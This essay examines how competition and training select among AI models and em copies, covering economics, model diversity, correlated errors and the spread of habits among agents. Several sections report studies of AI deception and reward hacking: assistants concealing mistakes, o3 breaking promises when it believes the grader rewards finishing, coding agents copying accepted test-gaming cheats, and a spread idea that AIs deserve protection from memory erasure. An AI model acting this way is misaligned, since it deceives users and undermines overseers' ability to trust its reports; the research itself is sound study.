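Suppose hardware costs 2 dollars an hour, and an em can work well for eight hours before it needs 16 hours of sleep and free time. Its family pays for 24 hours of hardware and gets eight hours of work, which comes to 6 dollars per working hour. A second family saves a rested em, runs a new copy of it for each shift and deletes that copy when the shift ends. It pays 2 dollars per working hour, so it can charge less than half the first family's price and still make a profit.

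The drawback is that a worker restarted from the same saved state keeps nothing it learns on the job. When a reader at Econlib asked why anyone would keep an em chef running after it had produced a recipe, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A family could partly avoid this loss by letting one copy in a hundred rest and keep its memories, then starting the next day's hundred copies from that one. The cost per working hour would rise only to 2.04 dollars, but the family would lose everything the other 99 had learned unless they wrote it down.

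Ems would need unusual values to agree to deletion. Operators of trained models already end sessions routinely, and a model's willingness to be deleted would matter to them only if it had some tendency to resist. Shulman's argument also leaves open whom the copies would serve. He thought strong loyalty within a family of copies could make the family more dangerous, because its members could act together against human interests. But he thought loyalty could also help the family keep agreements that solve problems between groups.

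### Leisure, play and consciousness

Bostrom points out that many things people enjoy, such as play, music and humour, could become a waste of resources. These may have helped our ancestors reproduce, partly because they are hard to fake and so show others how healthy and clever someone is. If employers can test ability directly, a mind gains nothing by spending time on such displays.

Under the earlier wage formula, an em would have little free time. If its hardware costs 2 dollars an hour, it has to pay 48 dollars a day whether or not it works. At a wage of 2.50 dollars an hour, it must work 19.2 hours a day to cover this, leaving 4.8 hours for everything else. At a wage of 2 dollars, it has no free time except for rest that improves its work enough to make up for the lost hours.

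Consciousness could disappear in a similar way, according to Bostrom. A mind might hand over first its arithmetic, then its negotiations, then its planning to specialized programs that do the job better or more cheaply. Each step could be voluntary and profitable, yet the result might be a rich, technologically brilliant society in which nobody experiences anything, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children".

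Whether competition would remove consciousness depends on whether a system can do the work without it, which nobody knows. A reader at Econlib suggested that anyone able to emulate a brain could remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that we don't know of any part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. In Bostrom's version, programs replace the mind piece by piece, so consciousness doesn't need to be a separate part. But if consciousness comes with any system that plans and keeps track of its own thinking, competition couldn't remove it without removing those abilities too.

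### Selfishness and deception

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, suppose two AI assistants each make a serious mistake for 10 per cent of their customers every month. One always reports its mistakes, and the affected customers cancel. The other conceals them, so only half of its affected customers find out and cancel. The honest assistant keeps 90 per cent of its customers each month, while the other keeps 95 per cent. If they start with equal numbers, the one that conceals its mistakes has nearly twice as many customers after a year.

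Animals cooperate partly because they help relatives and return favours. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms would lead AI systems to cooperate mostly with each other rather than with people, because they have more in common with each other and people may eventually have little to offer them in return.

Concealment helps the assistant in the example only because half the customers never find out. If audits uncovered every mistake, concealment would no longer help, and if customers also cancelled when they learned of a cover-up, it would hurt the assistant. Hendrycks's prediction is therefore strongest for work that customers can't easily check. Caplan's docile worker and Hendrycks's deceptive one could be the same system, since an AI very good at pleasing the people who judge it will look obedient to them.

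### What models learn from a grader

Developers already select among behaviours when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both approaches get the same scores as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

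To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

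| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found that the models also sided with the grader more as training went on when the test involved harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar result in a second honesty test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies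 reports to a regulator.

This is good evidence that reward can favour attention to the judge, and it partly supports both Caplan and Hendrycks. The late version was obedient, but to the grader. It kept nearly all its promises or broke most of them, depending on what it believed about the grader. A buyer who saw it only when it was keeping its promises would have thought it trustworthy.

The study covers one company's training run, though, and the models hadn't received the safety training that might have changed their behaviour. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to make every model seek reward, and it isn't yet clear which differences between the models or their training explain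 the conflicting results.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

A strategy that starts out rare can win if it works on every kind of task. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

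A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 600 attempts in training, and each attempt makes any approach that works on that task 1 per cent more common relative to useless ones. Each kind of task has a trick that works only on that kind. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds on every kind, but the model starts out using this approach only once for every 100 times it uses each trick. With one kind of task, both grow at the same rate, so the ratio never changes. With ten kinds, each trick gets only 60 attempts and becomes 1.8 times as common, while the general approach gets all 600 and becomes about 390 times as common.

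| Kinds of task in training | Uses of the general approach for every 100 uses of the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 119 |
| 10 | 216 |
| 100 | 369 |

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a more detailed mathematical model, finds that enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts much less likely. In the example, if reward-seeking started rarer, it would also need more attempts in total. Both models assume that thinking about reward works well everywhere. If it takes longer than the trick or often misjudges the grader, its advantage shrinks. The same logic applies to good strategies, since carefully reading the user's request also helps on nearly every task.

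### How similar are training and the market?

In training and in the market, judges can see a system's results but not why it produced them, so systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons can succeed in both. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model in its standard test setup. OpenAI released it anyway, so a habit of gaming tests doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market.

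But training can strengthen one behaviour within a model and weaken another, over a very large number of attempts, while a customer can usually only keep or replace the whole model. A bad habit can therefore spread among models because it comes with a useful skill. Customers also differ from one another, whereas a single grader applies the same rule every time. Customers may discover a fault months later, tell others and switch, so they may punish deception that a grader missed. In the Price equation, the change from a model's training belongs to the redesign term, and customers' choices among finished models to the selection term.

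Selection in the market can affect selection in training, because a developer whose customers prefer an assistant that flatters them may start rewarding flattery in training. Flattery can then spread much faster than it would through customers switching products. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a closer connection. An AI might come to want deployment for its own sake, whatever reward it gets. It would then try to look like the product its developer wants to release, and selection in training and in the market would both favour it for that reason. This is still a hypothesis about motives, whereas the o3 experiments measured behaviour.

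### Would life at subsistence be bad for the copies?

Hanson doesn't think it would be bad for ems to become poorer as they multiply. An em who agrees to copying prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson adds that poor ems needn't suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion. They could have very good entertainment in their free time and retire comfortably when they could no longer compete. Since most ems would be poor, poverty also wouldn't carry the low status that makes it painful in a rich society.

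Hanson says that nearly all humans and animals in history have lived close to subsistence. Caplan replies at Econlib that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. He adds that owners who drive ems with threats would carry out those threats to make them credible. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that if an em lost even one copy to pirates, millions of stolen copies might be tortured into working as slaves. His favourable view therefore fits ems who control their own copying much better than ems who belong to someone else.

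Even voluntary copying raises a problem of consent, because the original agrees before the copy exists but the copy does the work. Selection also favours people who will agree to almost any life. Some may love their work and be happy with very little, while others may agree because they are terrified of death or feel they have no right to refuse. A lender makes the same profit from both, so competition alone won't favour the happy ones unless happiness makes them more productive. Bostrom leaves open whether it would, since constant anxiety might also produce good work.

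Because there would be so many copies, a small difference in how good each life is could matter a great deal. Suppose a rich and satisfying life scores 100 and a life not worth living scores below zero. A hundred people with rich lives then total 10,000, while 40,000 subsistence copies with lives worth 1 each total 40,000. Someone who cares about total welfare would prefer the population of copies, but someone who cares about average welfare would strongly prefer the hundred people. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the claim that a huge population with barely worthwhile lives could be better than a smaller, happy one. But if each copy's life is worth −1, the copies total −40,000, and their population is much worse by either standard.

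Nobody knows whether copies of trained models have experiences. If they do, low pay may not hurt them, since the money goes to the operator, but their work and how people treat them might. Asking them wouldn't settle the matter, because a model trained with a grader that rewards cheerful answers may say it enjoys its work whether or not it does. The o3 experiments give some reason to worry that training can have this effect.

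## Would competition leave many kinds of AI or only a few?

Customers could end up choosing among a handful of AI models or millions of specialized ones. Training costs favour a handful, because the developer with the most customers can spread those costs over the most copies. But modifying an existing model is cheap, and a small improvement at one job may earn enough to cover the expense.

### Why training costs favour a few models

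As calculated earlier, training that costs a billion dollars adds 11 cents to each hour of work if a million copies run for a year. A rival that spends the same amount but runs only 100,000 copies has to recover $1.14 an hour. If the two models are equally good and cost the same to run, the leader can charge a dollar an hour less than the rival and still recover its training cost. More customers then move to the leader, which lowers its training cost per hour further and raises the rival's.

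The size of the market limits how many developers can survive. Suppose customers keep 10 million copies running all year and pay 50 cents an hour more than the running cost. That margin brings in about $44 billion a year, enough to train 43 models at $1 billion each, but only four at $10 billion. The real number would probably be lower, since competition between that many developers would shrink the margin. A bigger market could support more models, but only if training costs didn't grow with it. If spending more keeps producing better models, the leader can put its extra revenue into training, and rivals have to match it or fall behind.

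### Hanson's few hundred originals

In the 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that a few suppliers dominate most kinds of product today, whereas no family makes up more than a tiny part of the workforce. Copying ems would make labour more like other products. Hanson guessed that most ems would come from about 300 people, out of the seven billion then alive. If there were 3 trillion ems, each of those 300 people would have an average of about 10 billion copies.

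The summary of *The Age of Em* on Hanson's website similarly describes the 1,000 most productive clans earning most of the wages. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as John, and would discriminate against less common clans, giving the common ones an advantage beyond their productivity. Both numbers are guesses, and a few hundred originals could still supply many kinds of worker. Hanson also expects a bigger economy to have more specialized jobs, and firms to build teams from ems with different thinking styles. Copies of one person could train as lawyers, plumbers and accountants, though they would share a temperament and perhaps the same blind spots.

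### How cheap fine-tuning supports niches

Among trained models, a base model is most like one of Hanson's originals, because a developer trains it from scratch and others can adapt it. Suppose a copy's work sells for 2 dollars an hour, and $50,000 of fine-tuning makes it 5 per cent more productive at processing dental insurance claims. The extra output is worth 10 cents an hour, so the company recovers the $50,000 after 500,000 hours, or a year of nonstop work by 57 copies. If it spent a billion dollars on a new base model for the same 5 per cent gain, it would need more than a million copies working nonstop to recover the money in a year. Many jobs are therefore too small to justify their own base model but large enough to justify their own fine-tuned variant, at least until a new general model does them better.

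A firm that wants to specialize doesn't need to train a base model either. It can start from an open-weight model, since the best of these are only months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models also limit what the leading developer can charge, as the runner-up does among Hanson's ems.

Current market shares suggest that no single developer is taking over. OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can use many companies' models, reports that DeepSeek received 26.5 per cent of requests in the week beginning 19 October 2026, and the three largest developers together received 65 per cent. Economists often summarize such figures by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. OpenRouter's figures give a score of about 6, which is what six developers of equal size would score.

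The leader also changes. In an earlier OpenRouter ranking, xAI was first with 28.6 per cent of tokens and DeepSeek had 5.4 per cent, though shares of tokens and shares of requests aren't strictly comparable. OpenRouter makes switching easy and doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or another company's service directly, so the whole market could be considerably more concentrated.

### Two million models, far fewer families

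Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models there and traced which ones developers had made from others. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over several generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct offspring were quantized versions, which are compressed by storing the model's weights less precisely. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but is meant to change its behaviour as little as possible. A count of named models can therefore greatly overstate how many different kinds of AI there are.

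People do use the modified versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, models given further general training for 16 per cent, and quantized models for 4 per cent.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how traits change from parent to offspring, by comparing the descriptions developers attach to their models. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models chosen at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. If a parent has 100 traits and each offspring changes 10 at random, each offspring shares 90 traits with its parent, but two offspring share only about 81 with each other. If both offspring instead change the same 10 traits in the same way, they share all 100 with each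 other but still only 90 with the parent.

The changes tended to go in the same direction. Licences differed between parent and offspring in 15 per cent of cases, usually becoming more permissive, even where the original terms may not have allowed it. Base models often listed many languages, while their descendants tended to list only a few, especially English.

These are changes in labels, though, and a label can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model may list only English because they tested only that language. Nearly a third of the modified models also had automatically generated documentation, which would make sibling models look alike even if they behaved differently.

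Models with different names and owners can also behave almost identically. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared one model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them. We therefore have to compare what models do to find out how many kinds of AI there are.

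### What variety is worth

Variety is useful when different models make different mistakes, because averaging their answers cancels some of them out. Let r be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. We can measure the size of a typical error by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean error. If every copy has the same error variance, the average of n copies has

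error variance = single-copy variance × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This follows because the variance of the average is a sum over all n² pairings of copies, divided by n². The n pairings of a copy with itself each contribute the full variance of one copy, and the other n(n − 1) pairings each contribute r times that variance. Dividing the sum by n² gives 1/n + r(n − 1)/n, or r + (1 − r)/n, times that variance.

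| Copies averaged | Variance left if r = 0 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 60% |

If errors have a correlation of 0.6 between copies of the same model, averaging any number of copies leaves at least 60 per cent of the variance. Adding a different model can reduce it much further. Averaging a great many copies of each of two such models leaves only 30 per cent if the two models' errors are unrelated, and 50 per cent if the correlation between the models is 0.4.

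### How similar are the mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on three sets of 1,000 language questions. In the main set, they had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli turns this into a number of independent votes using

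independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which is 1 divided by the bracket in the variance formula. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have scored about 94. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

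In forecasting, the correlation seems even higher. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation comes from the questions, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and it is unclear whether the human figures come from comparable questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A bias that is the same on every question doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging the models' forecasts doesn't remove it, so the correlation alone understates how much error the models share.

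Better models may not be more independent of one another. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Training on the same internet text or on other models' output could contribute, as could similar designs, but none of these studies separates the causes.

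An average correlation can also obscure a few problems that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because that is only 17 problems, a few errors in the answer key could account for much of the excess.

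### Does it help to buy from another company?

Many firms use one model to check another, and an error gets through if both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p, the chance that both do is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. In one version, choosing the checker from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another, that share rose slightly.

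The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces that share from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent. Today a buyer usually gains more from a better checker than from one made by a different company.

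Buyers have less reason to use several models when the models make similar mistakes. Suppose the best model has an error variance of 1 and the second best 1.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a simple average of the two has a variance of 0.88, so it is worth paying for both. If the correlation is 0.9, the average has a variance of 1.04, and the buyer does better with the best model alone. A model whose errors were uncorrelated with the best model's would be worth adding even if its error variance were nearly three times as large. Buyers who want independent judgement could therefore support a developer whose model was clearly worse than the best one, but only if it made different mistakes.

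Combining existing models often works little or no better than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting didn't reliably pick out the right answer, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Chen tested software that picks a model for each question and found almost no gain over always using the best one.

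### When there is no right answer

Similarity is harder to judge when a request has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how close the embeddings were, with 1 for identical answers. Answers from different models to the same request had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from an average of about eight models.

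Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated requests receive. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this standard is far too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief score about 0.7, so the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found isn't evidence of shared ideas. Some similarity remains even by a stricter standard, because pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

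Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how often people would give this answer if asked. The models could be less varied than people, or they could reflect what people write.

Operators can get a little more variety from the same model by changing its instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unexpected imagery or told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 34 per cent of the answers that fitted a clear category. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so changing the instructions is a poor substitute for using models that really differ.

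### When millions of copies share a flaw

Suppose a million copies are at work, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly each day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 copies fail every day, almost never fewer than 900 or more than 1,100, and an operator can keep spares ready. If all the copies share one flaw and the same event triggers it everywhere, all million fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but spare copies of the same model would fail too. A faulty software update or a malicious message sent to every copy could cause this kind of simultaneous failure. A flaw triggered only by an unusual customer request would cause scattered failures instead.

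A shared flaw can also do harm without a sudden breakdown. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random and independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, and if all firms used the same model for the same kind of job, 75 per cent would get none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since an unqualified applicant should be rejected everywhere, but a shared model that underrates a qualified applicant can also keep that person from getting any interviews.

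Each firm in that market may be right to choose the most accurate model, because when firms all choose the same one, most of the harm falls on rejected applicants. Competition could therefore leave less variety than would be best for everyone, even if every buyer chose carefully.

Having few models makes flaws easier to fix. A developer that runs all the copies of its model can repair them with one update, and testing one copy reveals a lot about the others. Open-weight models lose part of this advantage, because people who downloaded or modified one keep the flaw until they replace their version. They may not know they have it, since Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

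## How would habits and norms spread among AI copies?

Copies of one model start out with the same habits, and even models from different companies share many of their mistakes before they interact. Copies that work together read each other's messages, code and notes, and can pick up habits that no developer trained into them. Culture here means behaviour that passes between AI systems by any means other than copying weights.

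Culture can change a population much faster than selection among variants. A variant with a small advantage needs many rounds of copying to become common, but a habit written into a shared file reaches every copy that opens the file, without anyone starting or stopping a copy. An operator who chose a variant for its good behaviour may therefore find that the behaviour changes after the copies have worked together for a while.

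### How a habit passes from one copy to another

Habits and norms spread fastest through shared instructions and memory. Operators often give all their copies the same instructions, and agents keep notes in files that later copies read. Agents can also write the shared rules themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose rules in plain language and vote on them, and every agent then receives the winning rule.

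Copies can also imitate a teammate whose work they can see. A copy normally loses the habits it picks up this way when its session ends, unless it writes them down.

Habits last longer if training passes them on to new models. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote, because this is a cheap way to pass on skills. The new model doesn't get the old model's weights, but it can acquire some of the old model's habits, which every copy of the new model will then share.

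### How identical copies come to differ

Copies with the same weights and instructions behave differently once they have read different things. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed ten agents with no personality or memories at random on a grid. All ten ran on the same model, but each kept its own memory and received messages only from agents within five squares. Because they read different messages, they developed different memories and behaved differently.

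In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's memory affects its personality. They ran a simulated social network of 50 agents, each with a fixed character description and a memory that it wrote itself. They then gave saved agents the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent but kept their original character descriptions. On a set of personality tests, this moved the agents about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian one, slightly further than swapping the character descriptions did. All the memories came from the same extreme agent, so those of a milder one might have had less effect. Still, an operator who copies a successful agent along with its memory also copies habits that the weights don't contain.

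Copies in the same situation still tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a limited system all tried to get their jobs in by sending requests many times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

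### Attitudes that suit the group

In his blog post *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson expects each clan of ems to adopt whatever attitudes make it most productive, including a casual attitude to ending copies when that is convenient. He had forecast in 2008 that ems would lose their hardware once their training became obsolete, and that people would accept this because competition changes what people consider moral. Farming once seemed repugnant to hunters, but the few groups that took it up were so successful that they converted or displaced the rest.

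Hanson's modern example is a patient with several personalities, or alters. He says the public accepts that therapists get rid of alters, even though each seems to have its own beliefs and memories, because alters are easy to create and usually make the patient less productive. The example is weak, since many therapists try to merge the personalities rather than end them. The shift in values that came with farming is better evidence that values spread when they bring success, though it took many generations.

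Hanson also expects members of a clan to trust each other more than relatives do today, and clans to avoid arguments and competition among their members. These attitudes would help a clan do business, but an idea can also spread just because it tends to get repeated. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied teams of six coding agents in which one agent had instructions to persuade the others of an idea. A language model repeatedly rewrote those instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

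One of the ideas was that AI systems deserve moral protection. An agent that adopted it suggested in its notes that machines should have a right not to have their memories arbitrarily erased. This is close to the opposite of the attitude Hanson predicts, and it did not improve the team's software. His prediction therefore holds only if competition between groups is stronger than the spread of unproductive ideas within them. For now, such ideas are fairly easy to stop. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and that a short warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune.

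### Cooperation and conventions

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether agents could learn to cooperate by taking advice from the most successful among them. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds they met in pairs, and one could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. No pair met twice, so an agent couldn't repay a gift directly, but a donor could see how its partner had recently treated others. The six richest agents then survived to the next game, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

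Agents would end a game with 30,720 units on average if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything. Over five runs with each model, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those of GPT-4o became less cooperative in every run. Typical GPT-4o agents began by giving 20 per cent of their units in the first generation and 6 per cent in the tenth. For Claude, the typical opening gift rose from 40 to 62 per cent.

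Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average, and in the other two it gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if early generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to locate that threshold, but they show that copies of one model under the same rules can end up with very different norms.

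It is less clear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survivors had been chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues included populations without selection in their own experiment partly to settle such questions.

Norms can also form when no agent gives advice or drops out. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if both picked the same one and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and weren't told about the larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

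The populations favoured certain letters even when individual agents didn't. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents first chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, close enough to half to be chance. After failing to match with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By their third encounter, agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time, and M then became more common with each success. Testing a single copy before it had met any others wouldn't have revealed this preference.

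Agents that always used a different letter could overturn a settled convention if they made up enough of the population. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. But no agent gains from using one letter over another, so a norm that makes money for some agents could be much harder to change.

### Habits that travel in training data

A model can pick up a habit from data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, built from the same base model, on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model became more likely to name cats. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals. With the model's standard instructions, the training raised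 the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes one explanation of how a trait passes from one model to another. Instructing a model to love cats shifts its internal calculations in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it picks. Training a second model on those numbers pushes it in the same direction, and its taste in animals changes too. The paper also mentions experiments that passed on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The direction is partly specific to each model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that transfer between different models is weaker.

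Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when they changed the model's opening instructions after training, or when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without the add-on, and even between models with different starting weights and designs, but it used models not yet trained to chat. Sharing a base model therefore seems helpful but not essential. Since many variants come from the same few open-weight models, a habit could spread through a whole family of models even if every training example looked harmless.

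### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on bad habits, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests contained a mistake, so correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

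Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that could see each other's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of this gap could come from problems that made cheating easy. But planting accepted cheats in the team's record also had a large effect:

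| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's rate rose from 7 per cent alone to 44 per cent in teams mainly because of one sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Claude models don't always resist, though. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

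Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But other agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

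Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In networks without warnings, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. These results all come from one programming problem. No agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at Vaid's other problem, so the 44 per cent figure is a poor guide to how far cheating would spread in general.

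The habit also weakened when a fresh copy took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Later in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't. After a fresh copy took over, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Cheating could become permanent if a developer trained the next model on the team's accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether it would.

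### When would competition favour honest teams?

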